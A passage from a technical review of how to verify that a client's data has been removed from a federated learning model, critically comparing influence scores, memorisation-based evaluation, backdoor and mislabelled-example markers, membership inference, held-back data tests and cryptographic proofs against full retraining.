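| Model | Fisher information, C's actual labels | Fisher information, labels from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Unlearned, one step | 0.359 | 0.229 |
| Retrained | 0.363 | 0.228 |
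| Unlearned, overshooting | 0.491 | 0.174 |

With the actual labels, the original model has the lowest information and so gets the best score for forgetting, even though no one has removed anything from it. With labels drawn from the model, the overshooting model gets the best score. Neither version ranks the retrained model first, although both score the one-step model very close to it.

Like the influence score, Fisher information measures how sensitive the model is to the data at its current weights. A network that has memorized an example and predicts its label with near certainty has almost no gradient on it, so a low value can indicate either memorization or forgetting. The score is more useful for comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one than as a quantity to minimize or maximize.

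### How well influence estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang tested their estimates by removing one training example at a time and retraining the model. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. For a small convolutional network, the correlation over the 100 most influential examples was 0.86.

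That correlation is weaker evidence for checking a client's removal than it seems. The network had only 2,616 weights, and each test removed one image out of about 6,000. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1. Most importantly, Koh and Liang continued training from the original weights without the image, rather than retraining from scratch. The test therefore measures how well influence predicts the result of further training, which can differ greatly from the result of a fresh start.

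Sharp corners in the loss can also cause errors. The raw estimates were far too large for a support vector machine, whose loss is two straight lines joined at a point. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve raised the correlation to 0.95. Networks with ReLU neurons have similar corners.

In later tests, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found fairly accurate estimates for shallow networks but frequent errors for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, whether training penalized large weights, and which test example they chose.

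*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) divides the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts: retraining starts from new weights instead of the trained ones, damping holds the weights near their old values, training has not fully converged, the formula is linear, and the inverse is only approximated. It concludes that influence estimates are often quite good approximations of a model that fits the removed example less closely while its weights and other predictions stay near the original's. Such an estimate is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it does not measure the distance to a fully retrained model.

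More recently, Wei and colleagues tested several removal methods in a federation, including rapid retraining, which uses Fisher information to approximate the inverse Hessian. On the 5% of forget examples that the original model had memorized most, accuracy after rapid retraining was 53.33% with evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data and 73.68% with skewed data, compared with 12.80% and 12.15% for retrained models. This tests a complete removal method, not an influence score, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the Hessian approximation. Still, the result gives little reason to trust such approximations for a ResNet-18.

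Wei and colleagues use an influence formula and argue that its higher-order terms are negligible, citing the usual smoothness assumptions. Their experiments make this doubtful. They found the original and retrained models in separate basins, and a formula that depends only on the slope and curvature at one point cannot describe a move between basins.

### Memorisation scores: training with and without the data

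Influence can also be measured directly by training models with and without the data and comparing the results. The memorisation score of Wei and colleagues does this for a whole client. The original score, which Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* using a definition that built on Feldman's, leaves out a single example and compares how likely the models are to classify it correctly. A typical picture of a cat scores near zero because the model recognises it either way, while an unusual one that the model gets right only after training on it scores near one.

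Feldman argues that real data have a long tail of rare cases, which a model can only learn one by one. This applies well to client removal because a client's unusual examples are the most likely to contain information that no other client contributed.

Leaving out the whole client changes the score's meaning slightly. If a client holds two nearly identical photographs, leaving out one makes little difference, because the model still learns from the other. Leaving out the client removes both, so both can get a high score.

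In the three-client example, the original model gives each of C's negative labels a probability of 0.50 and the retrained model gives each 0.35, so the score is 0.15. For C's two positive labels the score is −0.15, because the retrained model, which excludes C, predicts them better.

### Grouped Memorization Evaluation

Wei and colleagues' Grouped Memorization Evaluation, presented at the KDD conference in 2026, turns these scores into a check of unlearning:

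1. Retrain several models without the leaving client. Wei and colleagues used three.
2. Compute each forget example's memorisation score from the original model and the average of the retrained models.
3. Sort the examples by score and divide them into five groups: the top 5%, the next three groups of 5%, and the remaining 80%.
4. Measure the unlearned model's accuracy on each group and compare it with that of the retrained models.

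A removal method passes if the model it produces is close to the retrained models in every group. Wei and colleagues treat the top 20% as memorized and the rest as knowledge that other clients' data also support. The cut-off is a convention, and a client with unusual data could easily have a larger memorized share.

The paper applied the evaluation to seven removal methods in federations of ten clients, including its own method, FedMemPrune. FedMemPrune finds the weights with the smallest gradients on the remaining clients' data, resets them to random starting values and trains the model further without the leaving client. The table compares the methods' accuracy on the top 5%. The last column gives the largest gap from retraining among the other six methods, measured on all the forget data.

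| Data | Retrained | FedMemPrune | Six other methods | Largest gap on all forget data, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 12.80% | 20.27% | 36.40% to 77.87% | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 12.15% | 23.99% | 30.22% to 77.10% | 8.77 |
| CIFAR-100, even | 23.20% | 30.80% | 47.47% to 60.67% | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-100, skewed | 21.74% | 27.25% | 42.90% to 56.09% | 4.55 |
| Handwritten characters, even | 47.39% | 53.06% | 48.50% to 74.78% | 3.03 |

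On the full forget data, all six methods look close to retraining. On the top group, most are 20 to 65 points more accurate than the retrained models. Averaging over the whole client obscures this gap because 80% of the client's examples are in the last group, where the methods and the retrained models mostly agree.

The evaluation also shows that further training alone can leave much of a client's influence in place. On skewed CIFAR-10 data, continuing to train on the remaining clients left the model with 86.60% accuracy on the top group, compared with 15.89% for retraining. When each client held a single class that no other client had, further training reduced accuracy on the forget data to zero in every group.

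The spread of the retrained models' scores supports the earlier suspicion that the same models both sorted and scored the examples. In another CIFAR-10 test, with moderately skewed data, the retrained models averaged 15.07% accuracy on the top group, with a standard deviation of 10.66 points. In each of the top four groups, the standard deviation was 0.71 times the average. Accuracies of 0%, 22.6% and 22.6% would produce these figures for the top group, and the same pattern fits the other three. One retrained model alone probably determined the sorting. The top groups would then consist of images that this model got wrong, so its accuracy on them would have to be zero.

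If so, a fresh retrained model would score about 23% in that test, not 15%. The 12.80% for evenly distributed CIFAR-10 is consistent with an average of 0%, 16.4% and 22.0%, and without the zero the average is 19.2%. FedMemPrune's 20.27% would then almost match the target, while the other methods would still be at least 17 points too high. A checker can avoid the problem by using some retrained models to sort the examples and different ones for the comparison.

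On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, a retrained model also had oddly high accuracy on the forget data, at 90.31% compared with 74.79% on test images, although both should be new to it. Shared images would explain the gap. If each client drew its 5,000 images independently from the same 50,000, about 61% of the leaving client's images (1 − 0.9⁹) would also belong to at least one other client. With perfect accuracy on those and 74.79% on the rest, the total would be 90.2%. In a nearly even split made by a different procedure, the two accuracies were 77.76% and 78.59%, as expected. Anyone reusing the evaluation should check for shared images first, because removing a client's influence doesn't require the model to forget images that other clients still hold.

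The main obstacle to using the evaluation on a real request is how long it takes. FedMemPrune takes about half as long as retraining, so retraining three models takes about six times as long as the removal itself. Three models also give noisy scores for single examples. If retrained models sometimes give an image's correct class a probability near one and other times near zero, the average of three can easily be off by 0.29, which is enough to move the image into a different group.

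Feldman and Zhang avoided retraining separately for each example by training thousands of models on random subsets of the data. Each model served as a retrained model for all the examples it had not seen. A federation could do the same with clients. With ten clients, for example, it could train ten models that each leave out two clients, so that every client is left out of two models. Each of those two models also lacks another client's data, so it only approximates a model retrained without the first client. The federation would also have to train all ten models before any client asks to leave.

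## What happened when the measures were run on the same removals

Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the measures by running accuracy, loss, uniform-output divergence and influence on the same models before and after the same removals. They concluded that the four measures, applied only to the leaving client's data, could not properly verify five of the seven removal methods. But in their results, at least three of those five methods appear to have removed very little.

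### A visible change as the sign of success

The comparison covers seven datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, a subset of ImageNet photographs, faces, skin lesions, chest X-rays and spoken commands. For each dataset, 100 clients held equal, non-overlapping shares of the data, and ten trained in each round. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 rounds. The leaving client gave notice at round 110, and the server began the removal at round 120.

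During this time the client keeps downloading the shared model and computes a score ψ on its own data. It accepts the removal if

ψ(before) − ψ(after) ≥ δ

and otherwise leaves "with distrust". The paper lists no value for δ, and the experiments judge success by how large the change looks on a chart. They also use the absolute change, so a rise counts the same as a fall.

This rule doesn't use a retrained model, so it can't show when a removal has gone far enough. In the three-client example, loss, uniform-output divergence and influence score all change more for the overshooting model than for the retrained one. The divergence in this example rises after every removal, although Gao and colleagues expect it to fall after forgetting. Taking the absolute value hides the direction of the change.

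### Why five removals left no visible change

The measures registered full retraining and added noise, but not the other five methods: retraining from a stored intermediate model, three ways of subtracting the client's gradients, and the scaling method that Gao and colleagues propose.

If a measure doesn't change after a removal, it may be insensitive to one client among a hundred, or the method may have removed nothing. Gao and colleagues favour the first explanation and look for more sensitive checks. The second seems to fit the three gradient-subtraction methods better. In the published settings, these methods multiply the client's summed past updates by 0.01 before subtracting them. The server had added those updates at full strength, so one subtraction removes about 1% of them, and ten would remove only about 10%. The weights also moved no further than in ordinary training.

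A separate test with a planted backdoor supports the same conclusion. When the server did nothing about the departure, the model still assigned CIFAR-10 images with the client's pattern to the client's chosen class 30.4% of the time at the end of training. After gradient subtraction, the rate was 30.2% to 30.4%. On handwritten digits, it was 58.17% with nothing done and 56.17% to 59.33% after subtraction. Subtraction helped only on spoken commands, where it lowered the rate from 54.55% to between 29.8% and 49.35%.

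A properly retrained model would distinguish between the two explanations, because a measure that changes after retraining but not after a removal is evidence that the removal did not work. Retraining did produce a large change in this comparison, but possibly because Gao and colleagues define the "after" reading as the one at the removal round, when retraining from scratch has only just begun.

Another test supports this suspicion. The client hid 64 bits in the model's weights, and after retraining, 31 of the 64 matched under each of three rules for combining the clients' updates. Separate training would seldom produce the same count three times, but resetting the models to the same starting weights would. An almost untrained model does badly on everybody's data, so a large change on the leaving client's data would be weak evidence that the model had forgotten that client in particular.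 Noise also damages the whole model. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, noise had lowered test accuracy by 6.26 points and retraining by 4.17, while none of the other five methods had lowered it by more than 0.82.

Other experiments show that accuracy on the client's own data can detect a completed retraining for a client of this size. In the survey by Romandini and colleagues, which also used 100 clients with ten per round, the gap was 10.2 points on evenly distributed CIFAR-100. The comparison does not rule out either explanation for retraining from a stored model or for the scaling method.

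### A hundredfold change in the influence score

In their test of natural forgetting, which compared a model that the client had left with one that it had stayed in, Gao and colleagues call the differences "almost negligible" on all four measures. The influence scores, however, are hard to describe that way:

| Data | Leaving round, client stayed | Leaving round, client left | End of training, client stayed | End of training, client left |
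|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00000092 | 0.0000567 | 0.00000019 | 0.0000198 |
| Spoken commands | −0.007 | −0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.0000134 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Faces | 0.085 | 0.247 | 0.029 | 0.073 |

At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the influence score is about 100 times as large for the model that the client left. The absolute difference is only 0.00002, but it depends on how the scores are scaled. If they include the factor 1/n from the influence formula, leaving it out would multiply them by 50,000, the number of training images. The two scores would then be 0.009 and 0.99, a difference that would not look negligible. The scale also depends on damping and on whether the calculation sums or averages over the client's examples.

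The ratio is also inconclusive. An influence score adds positive and negative contributions that largely cancel, so small shifts in a few examples can change a near-zero score a hundredfold. On spoken commands, the score of the model that kept the client went from −0.007 to 0.006 during training, a larger change than the client's departure caused at either point.

The table doesn't give the score of a model trained without the client, or how much that score varies over several seeds. If retrained models scored about 0.00002 on CIFAR-10 with little variation, the client's departure alone would have brought the score to the retrained level. If their scores varied by 0.00005, the two CIFAR-10 scores would be indistinguishable. If the checker used the survey's target of zero, the client's influence would appear to have grown after it left.

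The other measures in the same comparison are noisy too. In the round when the client left, the model it had left correctly classified 69.64% of the client's face photographs, compared with 57.14% for the model it had stayed in. A client's departure should not raise accuracy on its own photographs by 12.5 points. The percentages are consistent with a client that has 56 photographs, so the difference is only seven photographs and probably reflects variation between training runs.

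### Markers made from a client's hardest examples

Most of a client's data resemble other clients' data, so Gao and colleagues recommend checking markers instead. They propose two kinds, both drawn from the client's own examples.

Forgettable examples are those whose loss varies most from round to round, because the model keeps learning and forgetting them. The client trains its local model on the 10% of examples with the highest variance in loss until the loss is steady, then uploads that model. After a successful removal, the loss on these examples should fluctuate again.

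For erroneous examples, the client takes the 10% of its data with the highest loss and keeps only those in the most common class. On handwritten digits, these might be sevens that the model often misclassifies as twos. The client relabels them all as twos, trains its local model on these false labels and uploads it. The loss on the false labels should be low, then rise once the server has removed the client.

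Gao and colleagues compared these with three markers from earlier work: a backdoor, bits hidden in the weights, and slightly altered images near the boundary between two classes. They ranked the erroneous examples first. On all seven datasets, these markers separated full retraining, retraining from a stored model, noise and the scaling method from the three gradient-subtraction methods.

Markers detected two of the five removals that the plain measures could not verify. The other three still showed little change, which again suggests that little had been removed.

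The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for full retraining. The server used ordinary averaging or one of two robust rules, which protect the model from corrupted updates. Krum keeps only the client update closest to its neighbours, and the median rule takes the middle value for each weight.

| Rule | Backdoor success, before and after | Matching bits, before and after | Loss on erroneous markers, before and after |
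|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 84.8%, 0% | 71.88%, 48.44% | 12.3, 28.1 |
| Krum | 6.2%, 0% | 39.06%, 48.44% | 14.61, 25.69 |
| Median | 9.8%, 0% | 40.62%, 48.44% | 12.14, 27.09 |

Under ordinary averaging, the loss on the erroneous markers more than doubles, from 12.3 to 28.1. These figures are probably totals over all the markers rather than averages per example, because uniform guessing among ten classes gives an average loss of only 2.30, and the client had just trained its model to do better than that. With a dozen markers, uniform guessing would give a total of 27.6, close to all three "after" values, so these too may come from a model that had barely begun retraining.

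The robust rules keep out the backdoor and the hidden bits almost entirely, leaving nothing to check. With Krum, the share of matching bits rises by 9.38 points after retraining, which still counts as a change because the measure uses the absolute difference. The erroneous markers work much better under these rules, but perhaps because the model already tended to predict their false labels. A model that had never received the client's marked update might also have a fairly low loss on these markers.

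Gao and colleagues call their two markers non-invasive because the markers add no outside data, but training a shared model to classify sevens as twos is still a mild form of poisoning. By the end of training, the erroneous markers had lowered test accuracy by 2.82 points and the forgettable ones by 2.73, compared with 0.53 for the backdoor.

### What a forgotten marker shows about the rest

A marker reflects only what the client added when it planted the marker, which was at round 110 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. By then the client had probably taken part about ten times. If the server goes back to an earlier version of the model, it erases the marker but leaves the client's earlier contributions in place.

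The scaling method, as its formula is printed, does almost exactly this. It multiplies the leaving client's latest update by 0.1 and replaces each of the other nine updates with the difference between the round-40 model and the current one. Averaging these updates moves the model nine tenths of the way back to its round-40 state. The client would have taken part about four times before then, and the formula does not remove those updates. Retraining from a stored model has the same weakness if the stored model already includes the client's updates. These are the two methods for which markers verified the removal but the plain measures did not.

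An attack that Gao and colleagues tested shows the same gap. After full retraining, another client uploads an old copy of the shared model to restore the leaving client's influence. If the copy dates from the marking period, the score on the marker (here, the hidden bits) jumps and the leaving client notices. A copy from any other time doesn't change the score, even though it still contains what the leaving client had contributed by then.

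The evidence that markers represent the rest of the client's data is a strong correlation between scores on the two. Gao and colleagues measured it over the ten rounds before and after retraining began (six for some datasets), for every marker except the backdoor. But if the server had just reset the model, scores on any data would collapse and then recover together. The correlation would show that markers represent the rest of the data only if it held across removals of different strengths, including some that erase the markers and little else.

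Wei and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 models, one in which the leaving client had ordinary data and one in which its data carried a backdoor, then continued training both without that client. The second model soon forgot the backdoor, but the first model's accuracy on the ordinary data fell only slightly. They explain that a backdoor contradicts the remaining data, so further training overwrites it, while ordinary data mostly agree with the other clients' data.

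The backdoor also faded without any removal in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It worked 84.8% of the time just after marking and 30.4% at the end of training. A client that waited long enough could mistake this 54-point fall for a removal.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) make a related objection in *Forgetting to Witness*, that a backdoor check confirms only that the model has lost the pattern, while features of the images that carried it may remain. They still use backdoors, together with membership inference, weight distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from a retrained model. They add a visual check, in which the client trains an image generator guided by the unlearned model and looks for its deleted data in the generated images. Their main example is a model that has forgotten the digit 3. The images would be harder to interpret for a departing client, because a model trained on other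 clients' threes would guide the generator just as well.

### More clients and uneven data

Gao and colleagues tested 2, 10 and 20 clients per round, and removing a client changed backdoor accuracy less with each increase. The leaving client supplies half of a round's average when there are two clients, but only a twentieth when there are 20. The backdoor was also weaker when the client planted it late in training or used a small or faint pattern. A small change may therefore mean only that the model never learned the backdoor.

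Wei and colleagues found a similar effect without markers. On the 5% of the client's examples with the highest memorisation scores, retrained models got 12.80% right with ten clients in the federation, 38.67% with 20 and 50.00% with 50. The more accurate the retrained models are, the less an original model can outperform them, even on the examples where the client's trace should be clearest.

Gao and colleagues repeated their test with two uneven splits of the data, where a client with unusual data might be expected to leave a clearer trace. They measured the loss on the client's data. Retraining and noise again caused an obvious change in this loss. One gradient-subtraction method changed it more on the more uneven split, and the remaining methods still changed it very little.

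Wei and colleagues tried a wider range of splits on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, and compared the results with models that had finished retraining. The table gives accuracy on the leaving client's data after the other clients simply continued training. The smaller the concentration parameter, the less evenly the classes are spread.

| Split (concentration parameter) | After further training | Retrained |
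|---|---|---|
| Nearly even (10) | 99.60% | 77.76% |
| Moderately uneven (1) | 97.73% | 74.19% |
| Very uneven (0.1) | 56.41% | 41.30% |
| One class per client (near 0) | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, accuracy on the whole client is more than 20 points too high, which anyone checking against a retrained model would notice. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' view that such simple measures fail in a federation. The disagreement is partly due to scale, since each client here holds a tenth of the data instead of a hundredth. The choice of reference also matters. Accuracy hardly changes after further training on the nearly even split, so the rule of visible change would give an inconclusive result. Comparing the same accuracy with the reference value of 77.76% clearly shows that the model has not forgotten the client.

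### Membership inference after full retraining

Gao and colleagues tested membership inference, an attack that predicts whether an example was in the training data, and found that it did no better than the four measures. They calculated the share of the leaving client's examples that the attack classified as training data. This share was not noticeably lower after full retraining than in a model that the client had stayed in, and it was sometimes higher.

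Gao and colleagues attribute this to similar data at other clients, which is probably only part of the reason. Similar data help a retrained model on the client's images, but also on test images. An attack that can tell training images from test images should therefore still classify fewer of the client's images as training data after retraining. If the share stays the same, the attack was probably too weak to identify them even before retraining, and passing it would not be evidence that any removal method worked.

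Stronger attacks are also unreliable. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, ran six attack-based checks on centrally trained models that had been fully retrained without 5% or 10% of their data, so the correct result is that 100% of the removed examples were forgotten. The last column covers the two versions of the paper's own method, which estimates the share of removed examples that look like unseen data in the model's internal features.

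| Model and data (share removed) | Six attacks | Random guessing | Method of Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (5%) | 39.10% to 88.67% | 50.06% | 88.89%, 92.44% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (10%) | 4.68% to 87.38% | 54.14% | 83.46%, 93.95% |
| Vision transformer, CINIC-10 (10%) | 15.33% to 89.84% | 51.04% | 91.44%, 93.62% |

In each setting, at least one attack did worse than random guessing. Even the best attack classified more than 10% of the examples as not forgotten in a model that had never been trained on them.

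Sun and colleagues warn mainly about the opposite error, in which an attack fails and the checker mistakes this for forgetting. They argue that the model's features for unlearned examples differ from its features for data it never saw, so an attack trained on ordinary examples may misjudge them. This is plausible, but their mathematical result only sets an upper limit on the attack's error, which doesn't prove that the error must occur. Their test on retrained models can't show it either, because every attack in that test underestimates forgetting.

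### Where the later comparisons agree

Like Gao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues have doubts about comparing weights. They found that a KL divergence between models' weights did no better than the Euclidean distance. The KL divergence was about 0.1055 both between two retrained models and between one of them and the original model.

They also give some support to checking a client's hardest examples. They sorted the client's images by how confidently three retrained models recognised them, and all three models got roughly the top 60% right. These images can show little about forgetting, yet they make up most of any average. Markers chosen for high or unstable loss are likely to come from the other 40%. The client's trace is largest there, but so is the variation between retrained models, which makes a single retrained model a poor reference for these markers.

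The later work also supports the finding that letting the other clients continue training is usually not enough. In a centrally trained CIFAR-100 classifier, Sun and colleagues estimated that further training on the remaining data made the model forget 63.01% of the removed examples, compared with 32.51% for a method based on Fisher information, 76.34% for Scrub and 89.84% for full retraining. The full retraining figure is the target, because their method gives less than 100% even when nothing is left to forget. The estimates became stable only with about 200 removed examples, far more than the 56 photographs that the client in the face experiment seems to have held.

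## Choosing and reporting checks for a real removal request

Researchers who compare measures usually simulate the whole federation on their own machines, so they have every client's data and can retrain at will. In a real removal request, no single party has both the data and the ability to retrain, so the choice of check depends first on who is checking.

### Who can compute what

| Who checks | What they have | What they can compute | What they lack |
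|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving client | Its own data, and the shared model for as long as the server sends it | Accuracy, loss and uniform-output divergence on its data, results on markers, the held-back comparison described below | A retrained model, the remaining data |
| Server | Current and stored weights, sometimes individual updates | Distance moved, and distance from a retrained model if the clients agree to retrain | All training data |
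| Outside auditor | Whatever the others hand over, often only the model's answers to queries | Output comparisons on the data supplied, checks of proofs and logs | Independent access to the data and the deployed model |
| Researcher simulating a federation | Everything | Every measure, with many retrained models | The real federation |

An influence score requires the leaving client and the other clients to work together.

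Many federations hide individual updates even from the server, using secure aggregation. As *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes it, each client adds a secret mask to its update, and the masks add up to zero. In the three-client example, the updates of A, B and C are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. With masks of 5, −2 and −3, the clients send 5.3, −2 and −3.3. The server gets the correct total of 0 but can't tell what C contributed. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, which makes the masked values look random.)

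Secure aggregation rules out any method that needs the leaving client's individual updates, such as gradient subtraction by the server or FedRecovery. It also rules out *SIFU* (2022), in which the server uses each client's updates to choose which earlier model to restore. Retraining still works because it needs only the sum of the clients' updates, and the leaving client can still run its own checks on the shared model.

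A removal can also start with the client. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) presents PUF, in which the leaving client trains for one more round and the server then includes its update in the average with the sign reversed and a larger weight. The client can also reverse the sign itself before sending the update. Starfish, covered in the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), does use past updates, but splits them between two servers that can read them only by colluding.

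### If retraining is possible

A federation that retrains on its real data can deploy the retrained model, so retraining as a check is useful mainly in advance, to test whether a faster removal method works. A small copy of the federation that uses public data instead of the clients' data is often enough for this. The copy should give the leaving client a realistic share of the data and mixture of classes, since both affect how large a trace the client leaves in the model.

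1. Choose the measures, the data and the rule for accepting a result before testing the unlearned model.
2. Retrain several times without the client to measure retraining variation, and confirm that the original model falls outside that range.
3. Compare the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget data, with separate results for the examples the original model memorised most. Then use the remaining data and test data to look for damage.
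4. If the outputs differ, measure weight distances layer by layer from a retrained model with matched random choices, to find where the removal fell short.

Weight distance comes last because a large distance alone is not a reason to reject a removal.

Mora and colleagues followed much of this procedure with a ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 and ten clients. They ran ten experiments per setting, removing a different client each time, and aimed to match the retrained model's values rather than reach the lowest ones. The first numerical column shows accuracy on test images, and the others show accuracy on the leaving client's data.

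| Data | Retrained, test images | Original | Retrained | Method of Halimi and colleagues | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 58.32% | 79.82% | 58.01% ± 0.7 | 72.81% | 62.36% |
| Uneven | 51.02% | 62.93% | 33.52% ± 4.5 | 37.43% | 33.74% |

On even data, PUF came closest to retraining, but its accuracy was still 4.35 points too high, about six times the standard deviation of the retrained models. On uneven data, its average was only 0.2 points from the retrained average because some clients' results were too high and others too low. The typical gap for a single client was 2.37 points. The standard deviation of 4.5 points is also a poor guide to how much retraining varies, because much of it probably reflects differences between the ten clients.

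*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* describes a stricter test for a copy. In each run, the auditor trains with a randomly chosen half of some candidate batches, removes them, and then tries to tell from the unlearned model which batches they were. If the auditor does reliably better than chance, the removal left traces. The test gave very small lower limits on ε for methods with formal guarantees. For gradient ascent, a Hessian-based method and further training on the remaining data, the limits often exceeded 50, which is far too high for meaningful protection.

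Passing the checks on a copy of the federation does not prove that the removal method will work equally well on the real one, or that the server will apply it correctly there. Even on the real federation, a pass covers only the chosen measures and examples.

### If retraining is not possible: holding data back

Without a retrained model, the leaving client can fall back on held-back examples, as suggested earlier for the uniform-output divergence. This requires preparation before the client joins:

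1. The client splits its data at random and keeps one part out of training. A hospital should split by patient, because two scans of the same person may be nearly identical.
2. Just before the removal, it runs the shared model on both parts and records the gap in accuracy or loss.
3. After the removal, it repeats the measurement on the same examples.
4. It checks each gap with a permutation test like the one for unlearned and retrained models, here by repeatedly re-splitting the pooled examples at random.

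If the model never used the client's data, this test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This limit follows from a rule that Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. If someone picks an item at random from N candidates, a model that is independent of the choice ranks it among the top k with probability at most k/N. Differences between retrained models don't matter here, because the test compares the candidates on a single model.

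The random choice has to come before training. Data collected later may differ for other reasons, such as a new scanner at the hospital, and the client could mistake that difference for memorisation.

General test images are not a safe substitute either. On even data, Mora and colleagues' retrained models were about equally accurate on test images and the client's images. But on uneven data, they scored 51.02% on test images and 33.52% on the client's. A client that used test images as its reference would accept a model with 51% accuracy on its data, more than 17 points above the retrained models' score.

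A small client may not have enough data for this comparison. In the survey's CIFAR-100 case, the original model correctly classified 87.00% of the client's images and 78.72% of the test images. It would probably have done about as well on held-back images as on test images, so the expected gap is 8.3 points. If the client had trained on 400 of its 500 images and held back 100, the gap would have had a standard error of 4.4 points, and the client could easily have missed it. With 4,000 training images and 1,000 held back, the standard error would be 1.4 points. If the client can't detect the gap before the removal, failing to find one afterwards is not evidence that the model has forgotten the client's data.

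The comparison also can't detect what the model learned from the client if it helps equally on the training and held-back data. Suppose client C in the three-client example had held back ten more labels with the same mixture of positives and negatives. The original model's average loss would be 0.693 on both sets, so the gap would be zero even before the removal. A closed gap therefore shows only that the model no longer performs differently on the client's training examples than on its held-back data, not that the client's general influence is gone. If accuracy on the held-back data falls after the removal, the cause could be the loss of that influence or damage to the whole model.

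### Other checks without retraining

*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits a set of examples the model should have forgotten into two halves and scores the statistical dependence between the model's internal activations on them. It then checks whether the scores are closer to those for known training data or to those for data the model has never seen.

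The check was tested on centrally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 forget examples at a time. It classified 87% of these sets as unseen for retrained models, 84% for models unlearned with random labels, and 3% for models unlearned with the single-gradient method of Thudi and colleagues. A membership inference attack gave nearly the same result for all three. However, the random-label models classified 98.63% of the forget data correctly, compared with 93.25% for the retrained models, so an accuracy comparison would have rejected them.

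The scores also probably do not measure dependence, because the method pairs examples from the two halves at random, and the expected score then depends only on how spread out the activations are within each half. In a federation, the known training data would have to come from other clients, so the leaving client could not run this check alone.

*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) scores individual examples using one additional model trained in advance. It tested recent removal methods and found both incomplete and excessive removal.

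A dishonest provider can also fake the outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built an attack that returns convincing answers while leaving the model's internal representations unchanged. It passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. Their check compares the internal representations before and after removal, and it rejected more than 99% of the faked submissions. But it relies on those representations changing, and removing a client whose data closely resemble everyone else's may change them very little.

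### Testing the VeriFUL criteria on full retraining

A check also needs a rule for accepting the result. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) proposes VeriFUL, a framework with criteria for five goals, but leaves the exact thresholds to each application. One way to test such criteria is to see whether full retraining would meet them.

| Goal | Example criterion | Would full retraining pass? |
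|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the influence is gone | Performance on the forget data drops significantly, for example by more than 90% | Usually not |
| Completeness | Small divergence from a retrained model on the remaining data | Yes, if the threshold allows for retraining variation, but the original model may pass too |
| Completeness | Low attack success, low influence score | Not necessarily |
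| Exclusivity: other clients' contributions are intact | Accuracy on each remaining client's test data changes by at most about 0.5% | Often not |
| Correctness: the removal followed the agreed steps | Every cryptographic proof is valid | Yes, if someone can produce the proofs |
| Timeliness | Within an agreed time such as 24 hours, and within a month under the General Data Protection Regulation | Depends on the federation |
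| Reversibility: the client can change its mind | The restored model matches the original | Only if someone keeps the original |

In the survey's CIFAR-100 case, full retraining lowers accuracy on the client's images from 87.00% to 76.80%, a relative drop of 11.7%. To meet the 90% criterion, accuracy would have to fall below 8.7%. A model with 8% accuracy would pass, although it would classify 344 fewer of the client's 500 images correctly than a model trained without them. The largest relative drop after retraining across the survey's six settings was 33%. If the criterion instead means percentage points, no model could meet it in the CIFAR-100 case, because accuracy starts below 90%.

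The criterion also contradicts VeriFUL's own definition of completeness, which uses a retrained model as the benchmark. The survey *Federated Unlearning* has a similar conflict. It asks for performance on the forget data comparable to the retrained model's, but also recommends maximizing the difference from the original model. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) notes that, for randomly chosen examples, low accuracy on the forget data is neither necessary nor sufficient for unlearning. A drop of more than 90% is reasonable only when retraining would also cause one, as with a planted backdoor or a class that no other client holds.

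The exclusivity limit has the same problem. Retraining changed overall test accuracy by more than 0.5 points in four of the survey's six settings, and by 3.72 points in one of them. The remaining clients' test results would probably change by similar amounts. Reversibility can conflict with erasure, because restoring the original model requires keeping a copy that still contains the client's influence.

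### What a proof of the removal steps adds

All these checks are valid only if the model examined is the one in use. They also can't show whether the server carried out the agreed removal, which cryptographic proofs are meant to show.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, let the leaving client verify that the server subtracted its past updates. Each remaining client commits to a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its current update, and the leaving client commits to a hash of the sum of all its past ones. The server works on encrypted updates, adding those of the remaining clients and subtracting the leaving client's sum. The hash of a sum is the product of the individual hashes, so the leaving client can work out the hash of the correct result and compare it with the hash of what the server returned.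 The check requires no training data, and a server that kept part of the leaving client's contribution would fail it.

The three-client example shows why a valid proof doesn't guarantee forgetting. Client C sends −0.3 in every round and A's 0.3 cancels it, so the model stays at 0 while the sum of C's updates keeps growing. The verified subtraction gives a weight of 0.2 if C leaves after one round, 1.1 after ten rounds and 2.1 after 20. The proof is valid each time, but the retrained weight is always 0.619. Further training by A and B would bring the weight to 0.619, but only because this loss has a single minimum.

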